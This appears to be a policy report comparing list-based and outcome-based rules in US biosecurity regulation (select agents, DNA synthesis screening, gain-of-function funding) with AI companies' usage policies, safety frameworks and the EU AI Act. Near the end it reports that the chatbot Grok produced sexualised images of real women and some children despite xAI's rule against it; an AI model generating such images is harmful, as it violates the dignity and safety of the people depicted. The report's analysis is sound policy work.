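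Franz (2026), in *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, adds that AI-assisted genome design is moving biological risk beyond "physical containment and select agent lists", though the article mentions this only briefly and is mainly about politics. Franz is more concerned that US oversight of risky research now changes with each administration, and that terms such as "enhanced pandemic potential" increasingly serve as political signals instead of technical categories. Rules based on function need such terms, which are easier for politicians to argue over than the name of a bacterium, even though the name may be a poor guide to what the bacterium does.

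## Do rules based on function or outcome keep up better than lists?

Rules based on function or outcome cover new agents sooner than lists do, but people disagree about what the rules mean, and officials often write new lists to apply them. The United States adopted two such rules in 2026. The July rule bans federal funding for experiments that could produce certain results, whatever organism the scientists use. The November rule governs orders of synthetic DNA and depends on sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that a screening rule treats as linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

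### Defining an agent by its sequence

In 2010, a National Research Council committee described a classification system that would have kept the names on the select agent list and added a test for each one. Software would have assigned an unknown sequence either to the listed agent or to its harmless relatives, whichever it resembled more.

This would have made the select agent list more precise but no quicker to update. A newly discovered pathogen would still not have been covered until officials added its name.

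Researchers later built databases that describe genes by function. An entry might record the species a gene came from and that the gene helps a microbe attach to cells or suppress the immune system. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began funding software for this kind of analysis in 2017. A company with such a database can flag a worrying gene from an organism that isn't on any control list. But somebody still has to decide which functions are worrying and which genes have them, so the database is also a list that can fall out of date.

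Experts disagree about how broadly to define a "sequence of concern." The narrowest definition covers only sequences that match a listed agent more closely than anything harmless, so it excludes any danger that isn't on the list. The widest covers any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, including the many virulence factors that harmless bacteria share. Flagging those harmless bacteria causes false alarms, which take up reviewers' time and may delay scientists' orders.

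*The Case for Limiting 'Sequences of Concern'*, the 2025 article that described the field's move beyond taxonomic lists, proposes limiting the term to genes with a demonstrated role in causing disease. This should reduce false alarms, but it brings back the select agent list's delay, because someone has to demonstrate that a gene is dangerous before the rule covers it.

### The change planned for October 2026

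DNA companies began screening orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, and describes US practice since then as "a progression of reactive steps".

On 29 April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Anyone with federal life sciences funding would have to buy these materials from suppliers that followed the framework, according to the health department's page on it, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Rutgers University told its researchers that, from April 2025, suppliers had to declare publicly that they complied, screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for three years.

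The framework at first defined a sequence as being of concern only if its best match was an agent on the select agent list or the US export control list. From 13 October 2026, the definition was also to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from unlisted organisms. The minimum length for screening was to fall on the same day from 200 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, to 50.

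This was a reasonable way to introduce a function-based rule, because it gave companies almost two and a half years to prepare their databases. But on 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was due that August but came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, three weeks after the date set for the wider definition. Suppliers reached that date without knowing what would replace the framework.

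### One agency for the list and the algorithm

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires everyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what these suppliers must do: send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

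The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff, explains that NIST will now set the standards and verify that screeners meet them. The health and agriculture departments will together publish a list of approved suppliers.

NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them, which could shorten the revision lag considerably. If all verified screeners work from one list, a single update can reach the whole approved market, and NIST presumably won't need the kind of rulemaking that took CDC more than three years for the SARS virus. The arrangement also lets NIST largely decide how wide the definition is, since each gene it adds widens the rule in practice without any change to the policy. Updates can't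 solve everything, because sequences designed with AI could escape comparison with known ones, according to NIST as cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

The requirements phase in over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027. For federally funded buyers, screening at 50 nucleotides may therefore start up to a year later than scheduled in the 2024 framework. The White House must review the policy at least every four years.

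NIST may not have the money to do all this. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time, with uncertain funding (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*). NTI points out that the policy itself makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If nobody pays for updates, NIST's list will fall behind like the others.

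### Buyers without federal money

The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Its implementation is supposed to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for doing this. Suppliers with some customers covered by the policy may decide to screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that he hoped they would. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they can charge less than competitors that do.

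This helps explain why companies have asked for regulation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June 2026 that calls on Congress to make screening mandatory. The signatories include leaders of American synthetic DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

Several bills are before Congress. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require audited screening by every supplier that sells to US customers. Another would direct NIST to develop technical standards. H.R. 10197 was introduced in the House on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Bills that don't pass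 before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

NTI wants Congress to combine H.R. 10197 with a Senate bill, S. 3741, and pass the result early in the next Congress. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would then review them every two years. That is twice as often as the November policy requires, but the law has also required a review of the select agent list every two years since 2002, and the latest one took almost eight years. Leaving the technical rules to an agency still seems wise, since Congress took more than seven years to make the class-wide fentanyl listing permanent.

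In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) writes that the main challenges include keeping the rules adaptable, gridlock in Congress, and the risk that industry gains too much influence over its regulators. Hopkins also thinks US rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

A law covering every buyer would still leave other risks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one tool among many. She would also spend more on vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help against natural pandemics as well as deliberate ones.

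### From 15 agents to seven outcomes

The government once oversaw dual-use research by combining a list of organisms with a list of experiments. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded, and a 2014 policy extended that duty to the universities and other institutions that did the work. The policies covered research only if it both involved one of 15 agents or toxins and had one of seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily.

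Before adopting the 2014 policy, OSTP asked the public whether this scope was right. Its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reports that 18 comments discussed expanding it. Eleven preferred the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven wanted a wider one. One comment suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research with one of the seven effects.

Two university associations, AAU and COGR (2013), warned that expansion could become "too resource intensive for institutions to manage" and drive researchers away. They pointed out that the select agent rules had already led some universities to stop working with select agents or destroy valuable collections. OSTP kept the 15 agents, explaining that this oversight would be new to many institutions and should start with a well-defined subset of research.

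Later policies moved away from naming pathogens. According to COGR, guidance from 2017 covered pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and a 2024 policy extended to any pathogen if scientists could reasonably anticipate that their changes would give it pandemic potential. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump called for its replacement in the same order that dealt with DNA screening.

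The replacement is U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It is described in its own text as a "shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Thirteen years after the comment that suggested dropping the agents, the government did so. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as work with a biological agent that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

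1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

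These are nearly the same seven effects as in 2012. The government has removed the 15 agents and made the consequences much more severe:

| | 2012 and 2014 policies | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 named agents and toxins | Any harmful biological agent |
| Experiments | Seven effects | Nearly the same seven outcomes |
| Danger required | Someone could directly misuse the results to pose a significant threat | "Significant negative societal consequences" |
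| Research that meets the definition | Review and measures to manage the risk | No federal funding |
| Doubtful cases | The institution and its funding agency | A single independent federal review body |

### Mirror organisms, computer models and the select agent rules

A footnote to the first outcome adds the creation of mirror organisms. These would be synthetic microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, and in theory they could threaten every living thing. A group of scientists warned about them publicly in December 2024, and the funding ban followed about 19 months later, much faster than the *Bacillus cereus* or SARS listings. Some scientists consider a ban premature. The drafters named mirror organisms even though the rule is based on outcomes, which suggests they didn't trust its general wording to cover them.

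The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use models or software to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to physically make or modify such an agent. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI models or biological design tools.

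The July policy leaves the select agent rules and export controls unchanged. According to the Congressional Research Service, no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity has enforceable legal penalties beyond those of the select agent programme. A scientist can lose grants for breaking the July policy, but can go to prison for keeping a select agent without registering. This difference fits the argument that criminal law needs named agents.

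### What the broader rule gains

In 2021 CDC had to add an entry for hybrids of the two SARS viruses before it could control them. The July policy has an advantage over a taxonomic list because a federally funded proposal to make a dangerous hybrid of any two viruses would need review or be ineligible for funding, even if no official had thought of the combination.

However, the policy would have done little about the anthrax-like *Bacillus cereus*, which arose in nature. A laboratory could store the strain for years without seeking or achieving any of the seven outcomes, so only a list or a much broader law on possession would have required the laboratory to register it. Outcome-based rules suit experiments, but they don't replace controls on possession.

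It is hard to decide which experiments qualify. The policy bars funding for research with a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes, but research that "could potentially result" in one may go ahead once the review body has recommended it. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It does not define "substantial risk". A scientist's funding may therefore depend on whether a risk is substantial or merely non-trivial, and two competent reviewers could easily disagree about that.

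Several organisations had warned about this. When the government was considering broader rules in 2023, the non-profit research organisation MITRE (2023) predicted that moving away from defined agent lists would make enforcement "much more subjective", and that institutions would miss risky projects or send every project back to the funding agency. In November 2025, EBRC (2025), an engineering biology consortium, called the definition in Trump's order "challenging to interpret" and expected inconsistent results if it stayed the same, but the July policy kept most of that definition.

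The best evidence on how such rules work in practice comes from a workshop on the 2024 policy, described in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025). Gillum, Knight and Vogel brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in Nevada in October 2024. The participants supported the policy's goals but found its wording hard to apply. Many asked for real cases showing what the government was worried about.

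One participant said that university scientists change the host range of ordinary laboratory organisms "all the time", and that reviewing every *E. coli* on campus would be a lot of work. Another had asked the White House for the further guidance it had promised on DNA screening. The White House replied that there would be none, and asked the participant to report back on what they and their colleagues ended up doing.

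The workshop is limited evidence. The organisers invited the participants, and the policy was not yet in effect, so the participants were describing problems they expected. But they would have had to apply the policy, and if they couldn't tell what it covered, the scientists they advise probably couldn't either.

### More work for reviewers

Under the 2014 policy, most scientists only had to check a list of 15 agents and toxins. Now every applicant for federal life sciences funding must state in writing whether the proposed research meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work.

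If it might, the scientist and the institution's review committee, which must have at least five members, first prepare a risk-benefit analysis. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, they then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The federal review body examines these documents and should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, though in an emergency it can decide within 30.

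The checks continue after the grant begins. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such a result can lead to the loss of current funding and up to five years without new federal life sciences grants. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern.

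These penalties give scientists a good reason to refer doubtful projects to a review committee or to avoid them. Either response would reduce the chance of missing something dangerous, but a committee that receives hundreds of harmless proposals will have less time for the few that need close review.

Rules of this kind also need revision, though for different reasons than lists. Since 2012 the government has issued five versions of its policy on risky research, and the latest calls for a review at least every four years. Officials rewrote the versions before the July policy because they disagreed about how much research to cover and how strictly to treat it, rather than simply to add a virus. Universities have to retrain their staff for each new version.

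### The response since July 2026

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the July policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. He also argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that independent review would stop funding agencies from assessing their own work. Independent review is a sensible reform, but the government could have introduced it with or without a list of agents.

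Scientists were more divided. Even some who favour tighter regulation feared that the vague wording "could complicate, not clarify, the rules", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which quotes a report in *Science*.

One of them is the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that he gave the 2024 policy an A minus and found it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the earlier guidance. He was less satisfied in 2026, saying in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* report, that the July policy leaves so much uncertain that it could prove too lax or too strict. The 2024 policy, which he had praised as clear, confused participants at the workshop in Nevada, so experts disagree about which rules are vague.

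Gronvall went further and accused the government of trying to discourage all research on infectious disease. She also objected that scientists can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The 2010 committee had raised a similar problem with predicting danger from DNA. A rule based on outcomes can only be as reliable as the predictions of the people who apply it, at least until the experiment is over.

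The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the definitions broad and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Hospital infection specialists were also split in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). One consultant welcomed the emphasis on oversight and transparency, while another asked which specific gap a further committee would fill.

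The best indication of what the definition catches is the research that the NIH suspended in 2025, after Trump's order. The agency stopped 40 projects as possible dangerous gain-of-function work, and 虎嗅网 reports that about half involved tuberculosis. Scientists don't usually consider tuberculosis a likely cause of a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly.

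The projects were to stay suspended until agencies had issued guidance and set up the new reviews. The suspensions suggest that officials read the definition broadly when no list limits them. But the new review body may still let many of the projects resume.

Institutions' first responses to the policy were administrative. UCLA (2026) told its researchers about it three days after its release. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an article for a federation of biological societies, explained the new committees, contacts and written statements that universities would need. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their committees, so it is too early to measure how many projects the policy will stop or how long the reviews will take.

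### How lists return

The July policy dropped a list of organisms but added a list of foreign entities of concern, which the director of national intelligence and three cabinet secretaries must draw up and review at least once a year. Federal agencies may not fund life sciences research in the listed countries, or research abroad by the listed institutions and people. A general standard would hardly work here, because a university has to be able to look up a collaborator before it signs a contract.

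Reviewers of experiments will want something similar. The policy directed agencies to issue guidance on roles, responsibilities and review standards, and directed the new review body to write its own criteria. If these include examples, as the workshop participants wanted, institutions will probably treat the examples as a list. One participant said that people need a list for guidance, but once they have one, things outside it "are now automatically okay". Neither Gillum and colleagues nor the participants found an obvious solution.

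The NIH has proposed one compromise in its general laboratory safety rules. Its current guidelines, which are nearly 50 years old, apply to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, so whether they cover an experiment depends on the technique a scientist uses. A draft policy would cover known or potential risks to human health from natural disease-causing organisms, most genetically modified ones, toxins and prions (NIH, 2026). The draft is much broader, and it applies whether or not anyone has altered the organism.

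The current guidelines also have an appendix that sorts organisms into risk groups. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency plans to put these classifications into supplementary material to help institutions apply the new policy. Safety committees will presumably keep using the classifications, since looking up an organism is much quicker than assessing it from scratch.

Moving the risk groups from the policy to a supplement should make them easier to update, because the NIH could revise the supplement without reopening the policy. The draft's scope doesn't depend on the risk groups, so the policy would cover a harmful organism even if the supplement left it out.

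## Who defines dangerous content for AI systems, and who can change the definition?

AI companies write most definitions of dangerous chemical and biological content, and their executives or boards decide when to change them. The definitions usually describe weapons or effects in general terms, so companies don't have to revise them for every new pathogen or chemical. Legislators have begun to write definitions too, but more slowly. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, took effect about 11 months after a public scandal and more than seven years after such an app first made headlines.

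### What the usage policies forbid

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a company's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, goes into the most detail on weapons. It forbids anyone to design, produce or acquire biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, "or their precursors or delivery mechanisms". A separate clause forbids modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" properties such as how deadly they are, how easily they spread and how well they resist detection or treatment. Neither clause names an organism or a chemical.

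The first clause works more like a catch-all than the class-wide listing it resembles, because many chemicals count as weapons only if someone intends to use them that way, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The second clause is a function-based rule and resembles several of the seven outcomes in the US government's July 2026 funding policy. The clause doesn't mention purpose, so read literally, it covers a scientist who adjusts a virus's lethality by making it less deadly in order to develop a vaccine. Life scientists can apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards.

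OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) cover the subject in one line, a ban on "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". The E stands for explosives. This is also a catch-all clause, so short that the people who build OpenAI's safeguards must work out almost everything else themselves, such as how to handle a farmer's question about a toxic pesticide.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no entry for chemical or biological weapons. It bans content that facilitates illegal activities, such as instructions for making or obtaining "illegal or regulated substances". Other entries ban content that facilitates violence or terrorism. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

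MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has tried to set one set of categories for all developers. Its AILuminate benchmark sorts harmful answers into 12 categories, including "indiscriminate weapons". Under that category, a model may describe such weapons and, in general terms, how they are made, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse making them. The category's entry mentions nerve gas and anthrax only as examples.

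The rule for judging answers is more informative than the category. Annotators accept common knowledge unless the user shows malicious intent. They reject answers that draw on obscure information, or assemble public information into a plan of action, in a way that would help someone do harm. The rule is outcome-based because it depends on what an answer would let a reader do. Annotators tend to mark truly ambiguous answers as harmless.

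AILuminate evaluates the model's answer, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies mainly address what the customer does. A customer can therefore break a usage policy with a series of answers that are each harmless on their own.

### From official lists to descriptions

Two of these policies refer to the law in general terms, but none copies an official list of pathogens or chemicals. Google's policy mentions regulated substances. Anthropic's bans illegal dealing in "controlled or regulated substances" and the circumvention of export controls. This wording covers newly regulated substances without revision. For example, the UN added 18 drug precursors to its tables in 2024, and neither company had to change its policy to cover them once national laws did.

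However, such wording is out of date whenever the lists are. It can also be too broad, since prescription medicines are regulated substances. The March 2023 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) mentioned only "illegal" substances, and Google added "or regulated" in December 2024. According to PPC Land (2024), Google presented that revision as a clarification of existing rules, not as new restrictions, but the added words made this entry broader.

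Some early AI tools for chemists used official lists directly. In 2023 researchers built ChemCrow, an assistant that combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with chemistry software and could plan experiments. When a user asked about a molecule, ChemCrow could look it up in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and the Australia Group's list of precursors. It was designed to stop if it found a match, and it could also flag molecules that closely resembled a listed one.

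A lookup like this is easy to run, and anyone can check whether it gave the right answer. But it depends on governments to keep the lists current. Before June 2020, for example, the same check would not have found the Novichok agents on the schedules. The similarity check might have helped, but the developers would have had to set the threshold for similarity. A lookup also suits a tool that works with individual molecules better than a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

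General-purpose chatbots now rely mainly on classifiers and on models trained to recognise requests that fit a description. Companies don't usually publish the detailed guidance behind these systems, so official lists may still play a part in that guidance. In the public documents, the lists serve at most as a point of comparison. OpenAI, for instance, uses a US category of especially dangerous biological agents to explain how severe a new threat would have to be, but doesn't limit its concern to the agents in that category.

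### Thresholds for what a model can do

The three companies also publish safety frameworks, which commit each company to certain safeguards once a model's capabilities reach a set threshold. These thresholds do not determine which requests the model should refuse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" level if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to the right tools, it can complete the whole process of creating a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had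 specified adequate safeguards.

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are similar. The lower one concerns significant help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerns models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. The footnotes define a well-funded team as having, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and limit the higher threshold to weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19.

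Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers all four CBRN threats and also has two levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, says that both levels concern help for attackers with low to medium resources. The lower level applies when the harm could be "significant" and the higher when it could be "severe". The commentary criticises Google for not explaining how the two differ in practice.

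Like other rules that don't name agents, these thresholds go out of date slowly but are hard to apply. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the "High" threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two evaluators could run the same tests on a model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

The companies also need to decide what to compare a model's help with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates keep each new model from seeming harmless just because the previous one was almost as capable. AILuminate's standard of common knowledge has no fixed date, so an answer that fails today could pass in a few years if the information becomes widely known. This makes sense for information already in every textbook, but it could weaken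 the standard if AI systems themselves spread the information.

### How often companies change the wording

| Document | Chemical and biological entry | Link to official lists | Published versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | Catch-all clause and function-based rule | Mentions controlled substances and export controls | At least 4 since September 2023 |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Catch-all clause | None | 14 logged changes since February 2021 |
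| Google, prohibited use policy | Reference to the law | Mentions regulated substances | At least 2 since March 2023 |
| AILuminate, hazard categories | Outcome-based rule with examples | None for weapons | At least 3 since April 2024 |
| Anthropic, safety framework | Capability thresholds | None | 9 since September 2023 |
| OpenAI, safety framework | Capability thresholds | One US category as a comparison | At least 2 since December 2023 |
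| Google DeepMind, safety framework | Capability thresholds | None | 4 since May 2024 |

The documents change far more often than the select agent list or the chemical weapons schedules, but few of the changes concern chemistry or biology. OpenAI's log lists nine changes to its usage policies in 2021 and 2022 and five since, and none of the 14 entries mentions chemical or biological weapons. The early changes covered matters such as apps that write tweets and the process for approving new applications. In October 2022 the company moved to what it called an "outcomes-based approach".

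Anthropic's wording on weapons has changed more. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned the design and use of "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or other systems designed to cause harm", without mentioning chemistry or biology. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) kept nearly the same phrase. The version that took effect in September 2025 named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their precursors. *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, preserves that wording. The current version, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, added the clause on altering agents.

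The 2025 change was probably less important than it looks, because the older, more general ban already covered chemical weapons. Anthropic had also described plans in October 2024 for classifiers to prevent misuse related to CBRN technologies, 11 months before its usage policy named CBRN weapons. The policy's wording is therefore an unreliable guide to what a company blocks.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributed the September 2025 revision to user feedback, new products, regulation and the company's enforcement priorities. It explained the new rules on hacking and the looser rules on political content at some length but didn't mention the new wording on weapons.

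The frameworks have changed faster. Anthropic published five of its nine versions between February and July 2026. Three revisions clearly affected the chemical and biological thresholds:

- **March 2025**: the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.
- **February 2026**: it rewrote the whole framework.
- **May 2026**: it revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

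The published reasons came mostly from Anthropic's experience with the framework. After the first year, the company reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some rules were ambiguous. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Later it dropped its lists of required controls for future models, calling them "overly rigid". Anthropic had the same problem with its lists of safeguards that regulators had with their lists of pathogens.

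The February 2026 rewrite had a different cause. Anthropic had committed to reducing risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful company paused while others continued. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that being honest about the limits of what the company would do alone was better than keeping commitments it wouldn't follow. But it also warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

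Companies have an interest in where they set the limits, so a company about to release a product isn't the ideal judge of whether a requirement is too strict. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its stricter security standard had to withstand. Eight days later, it released the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much, and it may be right.

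### Who has a say inside and outside the companies

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the framework propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to represent the public interest. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders reviews the company's threat models and recommends safeguards. Management may accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's framework mentions escalation procedures but, according to the GovAI commentary, doesn't specify who makes which decision or what happens when internal teams disagree.

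Outsiders can advise these companies but don't make the decisions. OpenAI draws on feedback from academics, independent experts, an industry association and the US government. Google involves outside parties "as needed". Anthropic goes further by seeking external reviews of its risk reports, and since April 2026 the trust has had the power to approve the reviewers. The reviewers assess whether Anthropic has judged its risks well, and they may criticise a threshold in public but can't change it.

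Ordinary readers have had some influence. According to Anthropic (2026), readers pointed out two unclear passages after the February 2026 rewrite, and the company corrected both within six weeks. Neither passage concerned weapons. This was faster than any formal consultation on the select agent list, but Anthropic could have ignored the readers, whereas US agencies can't ignore significant comments.

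MLCommons involves more people from outside the developers, with a working group that includes companies, academics and civil society organisations. The first version of its benchmark, in April 2024, had 13 categories but tested only seven, including "weapons of mass destruction", according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The first full release had 12 categories and a new name for the weapons category. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) describes an update that added French but covered no new dangers. A shared taxonomy could spread a correction to many developers at once, as NIST's list should do for DNA suppliers, but developers don't have to adopt the taxonomy.

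### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. The details are in a code of practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it over more than nine months, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused.

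The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its CBRN entry covers models that make an attack significantly easier or more damaging. Like the companies' own thresholds, it doesn't depend on a list of agents.

Signatories also have to look for risks that the code doesn't name. Each company lists the systemic risks its model might pose, starting from broad types such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. It has to consider past incidents and information from the Commission's AI Office and a panel of independent scientists. The code can therefore cover a new danger without an amendment, provided the company recognises it. The AI Office can challenge a company's decision that a risk isn't systemic, but only if it notices the omission.

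The four named risks have already shaped how companies organise their rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has risk tiers for these four subjects. OpenAI's older framework tracks only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI (2026) says that the new document applies the company's existing approach to the requirements of European and Californian law. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template, based mainly on the code, that developers can fill in to write their own frameworks.

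### Seven years to ban nudification apps

The AI Act also contains lists, and how the EU changes them depends on the consequences of being listed, as with its rules on explosives precursors. The Commission may add a use to the list of high-risk AI systems if the use falls within an area the list already covers and is at least as risky as the existing entries. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this by another three. They have to pass a law to add to the list of banned practices. The Commission must consider every year whether either list needs changing.

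The ban on nudification apps was the first addition to the AI Act's list of banned practices. The problem had been public for years. In June 2019 the technology site Motherboard reported on DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creator withdrew it within days, but similar services soon appeared. In September 2023 families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that someone had made such images of local schoolgirls. When the Act came into force in August 2024, it required deepfakes to be labelled but did not ban these apps.

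On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a set of amendments to the act, known as the Digital Omnibus. They were mainly meant to simplify the act and postpone some of its requirements, and they didn't include a ban either. In late December and early January, users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of women, and some of children. Parliament and the Council added a ban during their negotiations and extended it to AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

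| Starting point | Date | Time until 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on DeepNude | June 2019 | About 7 years and 5 months |
| Images of schoolgirls in Almendralejo | September 2023 | More than 3 years |
| AI Act in force without a ban | 1 August 2024 | 2 years and 4 months |
| Images made with Grok | Late December 2025 | About 11 months |

The revision lag starts in 2019 because the risk had been in the news by then. About six and a half of the seven and a half years passed before the Grok scandal. Legislators then took about seven months to bring a ban into force and gave companies another four to comply. In the Novichok case, too, most of the delay came before anyone formally proposed a change.

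Legislators were fairly lucky with the timing. They were already negotiating amendments to the act, and they had to finish before 2 August 2026, when the requirements they wanted to postpone were due to start applying. A separate bill would probably have taken longer. CDC similarly listed the Chapare and Lujo viruses at the end of a review that was already under way.

Company policies covered the subject before the EU ban. Google has banned content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery since at least December 2024. xAI also had a rule against pornographic depictions of real people when its chatbot, Grok, produced the images, so the failure was in enforcement rather than in the definition. For a large company, the EU ban adds a penalty of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

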